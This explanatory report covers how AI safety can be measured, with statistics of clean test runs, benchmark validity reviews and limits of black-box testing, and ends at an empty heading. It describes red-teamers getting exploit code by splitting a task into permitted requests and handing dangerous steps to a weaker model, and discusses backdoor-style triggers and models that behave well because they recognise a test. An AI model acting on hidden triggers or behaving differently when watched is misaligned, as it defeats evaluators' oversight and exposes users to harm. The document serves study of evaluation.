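# Whether AI safety can be measured, and what closed models mean for evaluation

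## What it means to measure a safety property

AI safety evaluation tests AI systems for properties related to harm, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon or a tendency to deceive users. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, answer requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carry out tasks with software tools. The companies that build them run most of the tests and publish the results in reports called system cards. Governments and independent researchers also run tests. The results are mostly scores, and people rely on them to decide whether a model is fit for release or which of two models is safer.

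Suppose a system card reports that a model gave harmful answers in 0 of 520 tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that this result is good evidence about harms that occur once in a hundred answers, but almost none about harms that occur once in ten thousand. What the tests measure also depends on earlier decisions about what counts as harmful, which requests to send, and exactly what receives them.

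### Three properties behind one score

A safety property is any feature of an AI system that is relevant to harm. If the 520 tests were requests for help with fraud, a score of 0 could reflect at least three such properties. The model may be unable to write a convincing scam, it may be able to write one but refuse, or it may write one readily while a separate filter stops the text before it reaches the user. Establishing each of these properties requires different evidence.

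A dangerous capability is something harmful that a system can do. One success is enough to show that a system has the capability, provided that other people can repeat it. A failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because the tester may have asked badly. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means trying to bring out an ability the model has by rephrasing requests, supplying tools and switching safeguards off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. The company ran its weapons-related tests on Mythos, which has the looser safeguards, because that configuration shows the underlying ability.

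A propensity is a system's tendency to misbehave when it could do otherwise. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), testers need to know a system's capabilities to see which harms are possible, and its propensities to judge how likely those harms are. Because a propensity is a rate, a single bad answer proves little. Testers have to count how often the system misbehaves across many situations like those it will meet in use, and such situations are hard to build. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a code-writing model, attributes the poor state of propensity measurement to the shortage of realistic benchmarks.

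Propensities also need a different mathematical model. Capabilities are usually modeled with a logistic curve, $P = 1/(1+e^{-(a-d)})$, in which the chance of success rises with the gap between ability $a$ and difficulty $d$. More ability never lowers that chance, but a propensity such as risk aversion can be too strong as well as too weak. A financial assistant with too little risk aversion gambles away savings, and one with too much never invests. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a "bilogistic" model that gives each task an interval on a scale from −3 to +3 instead of a difficulty. The tester estimates the system's position on the scale from how its responses fit the intervals. The extra work seems worthwhile, since *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that capabilities and propensities together predict performance better than capabilities alone.

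Resistance to misuse is the effort an attacker needs to get harmful help out of a system. Polite requests reveal almost nothing about it, so measuring it requires skilled people or programs that try to break the system. Their results are meaningful only when reported with the effort they made. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots results against the number of attempts an attacker gets, n, and counts the model as passing only if all n attempts fail. A model can do well at n = 1 and badly at n = 100, so neither result alone measures its resistance.

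Combining these properties into a single safety score would hide which of them had changed. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly argue for reporting capability and behavioural robustness separately.

### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, so that anyone can run the same test on another model. Red teaming is a search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Its usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. In both cases, a judge decides whether a response counts as harmful. The judge can be a person, another AI model or a crude program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that". The scorer is the judge together with its rubric, scale and threshold.

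The system being tested also needs to be defined carefully. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, splits its tasks or combines its answers, and the same model can score differently in different scaffolds. Developers do not always say whether they are including the scaffold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included scaffolds, memory, tools and guardrails.

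A tester's access to a model limits what they can check. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds) private, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download and inspect the weights of an open-weight model. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some of the internals, and white-box access adds all of them. Even white-box access is currently of limited use for judging safety. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that practically all useful safety assessments still rely on behaviour, because researchers do not understand model internals well enough to judge safety from them.

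### From the word "fraud" to a number

Harmfulness, like democracy, is a construct, an abstract concept that nobody can observe directly. Social scientists have spent decades studying how to measure constructs. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts for AI a framework developed by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Its four levels are the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instrument and the measurement.

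The background concept is everything people might mean by the phrase, including romance scams, fake invoices, forged payslips, code that steals card numbers, and tips for hiding income from the tax office. A bank, a tax lawyer and a pensioner who has lost her savings would disagree about what it covers. Problems arise at this level when testers don't debate what to include. Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad idea to a dataset. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping. Without an explicit definition, the paid annotators had to decide for themselves what a stereotype is, including whether a true generalisation about a group counts.

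The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer can see. For fraud, the definition might be that a response helps if it contains a message that impersonates a real institution, working code for stealing payment details, or instructions for moving stolen money. Each item becomes an indicator that someone can count. A definition can be precise and still be useless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A more tempting mistake is to define help with fraud as compliance with a request that announces a fraudulent purpose. This is easy to check, but it misses any help given to fraudsters who don't state their purpose.

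The instrument turns the definition into a procedure: 520 written requests, a judge, a rubric and a rule for adding up the verdicts. A judge can miss what follows a refusal. In tests on illegal drugs, Anthropic saw Fable 5.1 decline to name an injection dose and then describe how to inject more safely. The company's deliberately strict grading flagged many such answers. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases would have passed them, and it would also pass a scam letter that follows an apology. Bugs can also distort the result. Wallach and colleagues give the example of code that silently drops one indicator from the total.

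The measurement is the number the tester gets by applying the instrument to actual responses. Its meaning depends on whether those responses represent all possible outputs, the outputs of ordinary use, or the outputs an attacker can provoke. OpenAI builds its main safety benchmarks from real conversations in which earlier models gave less than ideal responses, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a set is useful for comparing two models but not for estimating how often users receive a harmful answer. An unreleased model has no traffic to sample, and old chat logs are a poor substitute because what people type depends on how the previous system responded.

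The tester then has to check the result without an answer key. Wallach and colleagues list several partial checks. For fraud, a tester would ask roughly whether experienced fraud investigators give similar scores when working from the same definition, whether the score tracks fraud or just any talk of money, and whether it predicts something outside the test, such as which accounts the company later bans. The tester would also ask what happens when people act on the score, such as whether a model trained until its score improves will stop explaining scams to people who want to avoid them. The framework has no threshold for "valid enough", as its proponents admit. In practice, it helps people separate disputes about the definition, which a fraud victim can join, from disputes about the code, which mostly only engineers can join.

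### A test can be consistent and wrong

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements agree. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without having construct validity.

Suppose a judge scores the responses to the 520 fraud requests and counts any response containing "I can't help with that" as harmless. If the model opens every response with that phrase but still writes the scam letter in 40 cases, the judge counts 0 harmful responses. Rerunning the judge on the same responses gives 0 again, as does running the same program at a second laboratory. The results agree perfectly, but a fraud investigator who reads the responses counts 40. More prompts would not help, because a larger sample reduces random error but not systematic error. This is why Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about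 validity than about the sampling error that confidence intervals describe.

Some current safety tests use questionnaires. Testers describe a situation to a model, ask what it would do, and rate the answer for safety. The answers may well be stable, but people want to draw conclusions about agents, meaning models that act through tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* rejects that inference. For a model, writing that it would never empty a customer's account is a different behaviour from leaving the account alone when it has the password.

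### Whether a model has safety properties at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with few exceptions, safety questions cannot even be asked about a model alone, because harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what setting. This objection is more basic than a complaint about bad instruments. They made it in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

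Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is fraud. A phishing email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The text itself is harmless, and the malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never sees. To refuse phishing emails reliably, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Better training cannot fix this, because the attacker controls what information the model receives and can always leave out the incriminating part. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the point where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. In their view, every model is open to misuse, so there is no point in red teaming a model to find out whether it is, but red teaming can give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

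Later evidence supports much of this. In one round of outside testing that Anthropic reports, red teamers spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working software exploits out of Fable 5.1. They never got one from Fable alone, but in four sessions they got one by splitting the job into requests that Anthropic's policy mostly or wholly permits and having a weaker model supply the dangerous steps. This shows how innocuous-looking answers can add up to an attack, though it may not show much added danger, because Anthropic expects that weaker models could do much the same unaided.

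Even without an attacker, the safety of an answer can depend on who receives it. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from three leading models to questions about health and personal finance. An AI judge rated each answer twice, first for a generic user and then for a user whose circumstances were described. The answers were rated about 5 out of 7 ("safe") for generic users, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. Including some of the user's circumstances in the question did not close the gap. Nobody had validated the judge against human experts at scale, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

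McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, while work on frontier AI usually assesses the model apart from any application. Drawing on the engineer Nancy Leveson, *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes the stronger claim that safety emerges from a whole system and is never a property of one component.

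Still, the essay's title is broader than its argument supports. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss misuse, and they concede exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Their biology example is also dated. In 2024 they stressed that information about pathogens was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. That judgement is about the model itself, and it is useful even before anyone has settled who will use the model. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) made a similar point about remedies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system around it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

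A safety measurement is better stated as a conditional claim than an unconditional one. The boiling point of water depends on air pressure, so chemists measure it at a stated pressure. Kaur similarly treats an observed harm rate as belonging to the model, the way of eliciting answers, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method together. Changing any of the last four can change the rate while the model stays the same. Anthropic has published an example. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests through the programming interface with no system prompt, and to 99.53% on the company's consumer site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions to every conversation. Harmful responses dropped from about one in nineteen to about one in two hundred, with identical weights. Both figures can be correct because they describe different settings.

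On this view, "0 of 520" is incomplete without the conditions of the test. A complete version would be something like "This version of the model, with this system prompt and no filters, received these 520 requests once each and gave no response that this judge counted as harmful under this rubric." Another laboratory with the same materials could check that finding, and a buyer could use it to compare two models. With a closed model, though, only the developer may be able to supply all of these details.

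A tester can measure how often a model writes a scam when the conversation reveals the purpose. But a set of 520 prompts can't show how much fraud the model adds to the world, because that depends on factors outside the model's input, including mail filters, banks and what fraudsters could already do without it.

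## What mathematics says a test can establish

Probability theory can turn a clean result, such as 0 harmful answers in 520, into a statement about how much harm the model may still do. Let $p$ be the model's harm rate, the chance that a randomly chosen test request gets a harmful answer. Each request then gets a harmless answer with probability $1-p$. If the tests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, these probabilities multiply. The model passes $n$ tests cleanly with probability

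$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 520$, this comes to 0.594. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand requests therefore has a 59% chance of passing a 520-request test with no harmful answers. Kaur calls such a pass a false certification.

After a clean run of $n$ tests, a tester looks for harm rates $p$ that would have given that result a chance of 5% or less, the conventional threshold. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the lowest such rate, $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which for 520 tests is 0.57%, or one in 174. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the answer is close to $3/n$, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their keyhole operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings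 of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it when a side effect never appears in a trial.

The 0.57% is a ceiling, not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. The 95% means that a model with a higher rate would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the ceiling, since that probability would depend on what the tester believed beforehand. The ceiling is still more informative than the count of zero failures. If a service handles a million requests a day and they resemble the test requests, 520 clean tests are compatible with about 5,700 harmful answers a day.

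The table gives the chance of a clean run for several harm rates, and the number of tests needed to keep that chance below 5%.

| True harm rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
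| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

Ruling out a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. These suites are large enough to rule out harms that occur once in a hundred answers, but comparing two models takes more prompts. A tester using AdvBench has a 23% chance of noticing that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts for each model.

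### Aircraft software in 1993

Engineers who wrote software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced the same mathematical problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used another form of the same formula. A program that fails with probability $p$ on each input fails at least once in $n$ inputs with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. They considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which works out to about one failure every ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

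In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and the program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another $t$ hours is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50:50 chance of surviving another 1,000. Similarly, someone who starts out thinking every harm rate equally likely and then sees clean answers to 520 prompts should give about even odds that the next 520 will all be clean too.

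Anyone who wants to be much more confident than that needs evidence from outside the test. Littlewood and Strigini describe an engineer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The engineer essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins. They looked for good grounds for such a belief, including the developer's track record, mathematical proofs and backup systems, and found that each helped but that even together they were far from enough to justify it.

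Backup systems looked the most promising, because failure rates multiply if the systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program, each failing once in a million runs. If the versions were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. An AI company that multiplies the failure rate of its model's refusals by the failure rate of its filter is also assuming that the two fail independently.

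Computing has become much cheaper since 1993. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that very long simulated test runs had become feasible, and they denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. With more tests available, they worried more about whether they could trust the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether an output is correct. In AI testing the oracle is the judge. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the ceiling on the rate of harmful answers after 520 clean tests rises from 0.57% to 1.15%.

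### How far a clean run should move belief

Kaur's contribution is to measure the strength of a clean result as evidence. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the harm rate is $p$, and that it is half of $p$. Kaur chose a halving because it is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

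$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the result is equally likely under both rates, so it is no evidence for either. For 520 clean tests and $p = 0.01$, the ratio is 0.07, so someone who began with even odds on the two rates should give the higher one a probability of about 7%. For $p = 0.001$ the ratio is 0.77 and that probability is 44%. For $p = 0.0001$ the ratio is 0.97, and the probability stays close to 50%.

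These numbers depend on comparing a harm rate with half that rate. If the alternative to one harm in a thousand were no harm, the ratio would be $(1-p)^n$, or 0.59, which is stronger evidence than 0.77. The sample sizes differ for the same reason. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 clean prompts keep the chance of false certification below 5%, but shifting the odds between 1% and 0.5% by a factor of ten takes 458.

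Kaur, writing partly in response to critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless, points out that a clean run can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. Suppose exactly one of the 520 answers is harmful. The higher rate makes the failure twice as likely but the 519 clean answers less likely, so the ratio is 2 times the clean-run ratio for 519 prompts. The two results are equally strong evidence when $p$ is about 0.00133, or one in 750. A single failure is more informative than a clean run for rarer harms and less informative for more common ones. Doubling the number of prompts roughly halves this value of $p$.

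This is correct but easy to misread. Kaur's example is a harm rate of 1%, at which the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But at that rate, one failure in 520 is also evidence for the lower rate, because a tester would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. A single failure counts against the model only when $p$ is below about one in 375, so a clean run outweighs a failure that counts against the model only for harm rates between one in 750 and one in 375. The comparison also does not apply to dangerous capabilities, where one repeatable success is enough to establish one.

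### How much evidence is enough

The 5% convention takes no account of what a mistake would cost. Kaur replaces it with a rule from decision theory. Let $C$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let $O$ be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. After a result with likelihood ratio $\Lambda$, the odds are $O\Lambda$. Release is the cheaper choice when $O\Lambda C$ is at most 1, so the test has to achieve

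$$\Lambda \le \frac{1}{C\,O}.$$

For a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, the required ratio is 0.01. Reaching it takes 915 clean prompts if the harm rate in question is 1%, about 9,200 if it is 0.1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

The rarity of the harm makes a test impractical, and higher stakes add relatively little to the number of prompts needed. That number grows with the logarithm of how much worse an unsafe release is than a delay. If an unsafe release is a million times worse instead of a hundred times, the regulator needs only three times as many prompts.

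The starting odds work the same way as the cost, because the rule multiplies the two. If the same regulator starts at nine to one that the model is safe, 478 prompts are enough at the 1% rate. At a hundred to one, the rule requires no testing. A developer and a critic who accept the same test result, costs and formula can therefore still disagree about release, but they can see from the formula that they disagree about the starting odds.

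Using the 95% ceiling as if it were the harm rate is a cautious way to avoid the argument, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that this kind of caution can lead to worse decisions later. For example, a company that compares two models with clean records by their ceilings will always pick the one it has tested more, even if it has good reasons to think the other is safer. The paper recommends being "candid" instead, by stating the prior belief and using the whole range of uncertainty in the decision.

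Kaur also derives an impossibility result. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent tests, then for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even a run with no failures cannot halve the odds that the true rate is the higher of the two being compared. The result depends on the 100,000-test limit, which is an assumption about money and effort. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew more than three million responses from each of five small open-weight models, but by repeating the same 313 requests 10,000 times each, so these were far from three million independent tests.

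### Why 520 prompts may not be 520 tests

Benchmark writers often produce prompts from templates or by paraphrasing. If a model refuses one request for a fake bank letter, it will probably refuse nine rewordings of it, so the nine add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

$$1 + (s-1)\rho,$$

where $s$ is the average number of prompts in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a family, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a ceiling of roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this as a first approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the families directly.

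Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. Kaur's example is the model card that Anthropic published for Claude 2 in July 2023. Out of 328 prompts, four produced a response that counted as more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to every prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate users would care about. The effective sample size could be anywhere from 328, if the five responses to a prompt always agree, to 1,640, if they are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 547. The card's one hint is that the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one of the flagged prompts.

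Angell and colleagues show that testing one answer per prompt can greatly understate how many requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase could come from errors by the judge that labels answers as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, unless its error rate depends heavily on the model. Repeated sampling also changed the ranking of models, as a Llama model that looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B on single answers looked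 less safe after 1,000 samples.

Sampling the model directly is not the only way to estimate a rare harm. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it, sample from that version, and correct for the change. If the original model gives response $x$ the probability $P(x)$, the unsafe version gives it $Q(x)$, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

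$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Harmful responses appear often in the samples, and the method gives little weight to those the original model would rarely have written. With 500 samples, it can estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000, for which the rule of three would require 30,000 tests without a harmful response. The method estimates the risk for one request at a time, so the tester still has to choose the right requests. It also requires access to the model's internals.

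*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses a model's internals to compute a guaranteed minimum for its harm rate. A model writes word by word, so its possible answers form a branching tree in which every branch has a known probability. The program searches the branches most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The true harm rate cannot be lower than this total, however poor the search. Random sampling, by contrast, gives a minimum of zero whenever no harm appears in the sample. A minimum can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, which would require a maximum.

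Other researchers extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest risk of any single query grows predictably with the number of queries, and used the trend to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. Such methods can also rest on unstated independence assumptions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, reports that treating a model's internal signals as independent leads mainly to overestimates of these probabilities. An independence assumption is easy to state openly, as *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does by putting independent sampling in a numbered condition next to its bound on missed attacks, where a reader can dispute it.

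### When the harm has a trigger

These calculations apply only to requests like those in the test. Kaur notes that without a further assumption, a clean test places no limit on harm in real use, because the harmful behaviour could be confined to inputs that are very common among users but almost absent from the test. Kaur found some evidence of such a mismatch by comparing two benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. However, the messages came from ordinary users, and attackers' requests may be closer to the benchmarks.

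Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns the mismatch into a bound on the tester's error. Imagine a safe model, and an unsafe model that behaves identically except when the input contains a trigger. The trigger need not be sinister. Srivastava's examples are a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives somewhere snowy, and a language model whose testers rarely use toxic language while some of its users rarely use anything else. The tester draws requests at random from the test distribution, sees only the outputs, and has to estimate the average harm in real use. Whatever method the tester chooses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

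$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Here $m$ is the number of tests, $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of test requests that contain the trigger, and $\delta$ is the smallest share of real requests that contain it. $L$ is the difference in average harm between requests with the trigger and requests without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The product $\delta L$ is therefore the smallest possible gap in real-world risk between the two models. The last factor is the probability that no test contains the trigger, given by the clean-run formula with $\varepsilon$ in place of $p$.

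Suppose the trigger appears in one test request in 100,000 and one real request in ten. Suppose also that it always causes the worst outcome, and that there is no harm without it. Then $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $L = 1$. With 10,000 tests, the probability that none includes the trigger is 0.905, so the error is at least $0.025 \times 0.905$, or about 0.023. The factor of a quarter makes this bound conservative. A tester who has seen no trigger and guesses halfway between risks of 0 and 0.1 will be off by 0.05, whichever risk is the true one.

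After 10,000 clean tests, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 0.03% on the rate of harm, but the unsafe model in the example does harm in 10% of real requests. Both figures are correct because the ceiling applies only to requests drawn the same way as the test requests. The tester would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once.

Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each request based on earlier answers. The model in this case has triggers scattered at random over all possible inputs, so every new request has the same small chance of hitting one, however the tester chooses. The guaranteed error is a quarter of the triggers' share of *test* requests, multiplied by the difference in harm and by a factor slightly below one. With the numbers above, that is about two in a million, which is negligible. The error is this small because randomly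 scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The result therefore doesn't show that an adaptive tester would miss a large risk.

Srivastava needs cryptography to construct a large gap that adaptive testing cannot find. The trigger works like a password that people in the deployment environment can produce but the tester cannot guess in any practical amount of time. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the tester can compute valid triggers some other way. The result fits a deliberately sabotaged model better than an ordinary model in an unfamiliar setting.

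Srivastava also argues that a tester who can look inside the model can avoid this problem by using a probe, a program that reads the model's internal state and flags the trigger. The number of samples needed then scales with the inverse square of both the acceptable error and the probe's quality, however rare the trigger is in testing. With a probe that is right 90% of the time whether or not the trigger is present, an acceptable error of 0.05, and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 62,000 samples from real use and as many from the test distribution.

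The proof has a mistake, though. With the same probe, a trigger in a tenth of requests, and a model that does harm exactly when triggered, the true risk is 0.1, but the formulas meant to correct for the probe's errors converge on about 0.012. A simpler method is to run the model on a random sample of real requests and average the harm, which takes about 740 requests for the same accuracy and needs no probe. Most of the advantage over the black-box tester in the theorems comes from having this sample, which that tester lacks.

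### Assumptions that make the inference sound

Srivastava's bounds describe the worst case. They show that for any black-box testing plan of limited size there could be a model that defeats it, but Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models have the triggers this would require. Some inputs may well be rare in tests and common in use, but the theorems also assume that the model behaves *exactly* like a safe one on everything else, which is much less plausible. A model that turns harmful with abusive users would probably also misbehave occasionally with mildly rude ones, and a tester could find that. The assumption is more plausible for a model with a planted backdoor, or for one that behaves well because it recognises a test.

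The inference from test to use is sound if the tester can limit the difference between them. If no kind of request is more than $w$ times as common in use as in the test, the harm rate in use is at most $w$ times the harm rate in the test. With $w = 10$, 520 clean tests give a weak ceiling of 5.7% on the harm rate in use. In the worked example, the trigger is 10,000 times as common in use, and 10,000 times 0.03% is 300%, which sets no limit. The best case is $w = 1$, where the test is a random sample of real requests. Developers can collect such a sample after release, but by then users are already exposed to the model.

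The tester also needs trials that are independent or whose correlation has been estimated, a judge with a known miss rate, and a model that behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. If the model classifies the situation as a test once and all its answers follow from that classification, 520 prompts may amount to little more than one trial. Kaur extends the analysis to skilled attackers, for whom a whole campaign of attempts counts as a single trial.

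Finally, the system has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so a record from before the repair no longer supports the same confidence. A developer who finds a harmful answer, retrains the model and then finds none on the same 520 prompts has even weaker evidence, because the retraining may have fixed only the answers to those prompts.

A test score cannot confirm any of these conditions, so someone has to check them separately. Where that is impossible, developers can instead rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for the British nuclear industry that never let designers assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that had to be safer than that needed separate safety mechanisms. An AI company could likewise assume that its model does harm at the highest rate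 consistent with the test results, and design its filters, monitoring and access rules for that rate. It would also have to check how often the filters fail on the same requests as the model.

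## Reviews of the benchmarks in use

A clean test run is evidence about a model's harm rate only if the test items and the judge measure the intended harm. Any argument that they do usually appears in the paper that introduces the benchmark, so reviewers can read many such papers and count how many lack one. Other researchers run many models on many benchmarks and check whether the scores correlate as the benchmarks' names suggest.

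### What 445 benchmark papers leave out

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. The team began with 46,114 papers, kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models, and used an AI model to screen out irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts then checked the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded how its authors defined what they were measuring, which tasks they chose, where the items came from, how they scored the answers, and what evidence they gave that the scores supported their claims.

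Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one of the reviewers' examples. Counting the papers that gave no definition, about 59% of the benchmarks lacked a widely accepted one. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a difference between two models was due to chance.

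Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the phenomenon, state what the definition excludes, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. A model that reasons well shouldn't lose marks for failing to produce an awkward output format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task. A mathematics exam that bans calculators uses convenient numbers, so scores on it do not predict how a model handles large ones.
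4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination, which means test items leaking into training data.
6. Report uncertainty, and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail for the reason the benchmark is meant to detect.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the phenomenon.

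The percentages are less exact than they look. Usually only one reviewer coded each paper. When a second reviewer coded a random sample of 46, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means two reviewers would give the same answer about 76% of the time. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks, about 36, concerned alignment, so the figures describe the field as a whole more than safety tests. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including many of the tests in system cards.

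### Pass or fail, whatever the harm

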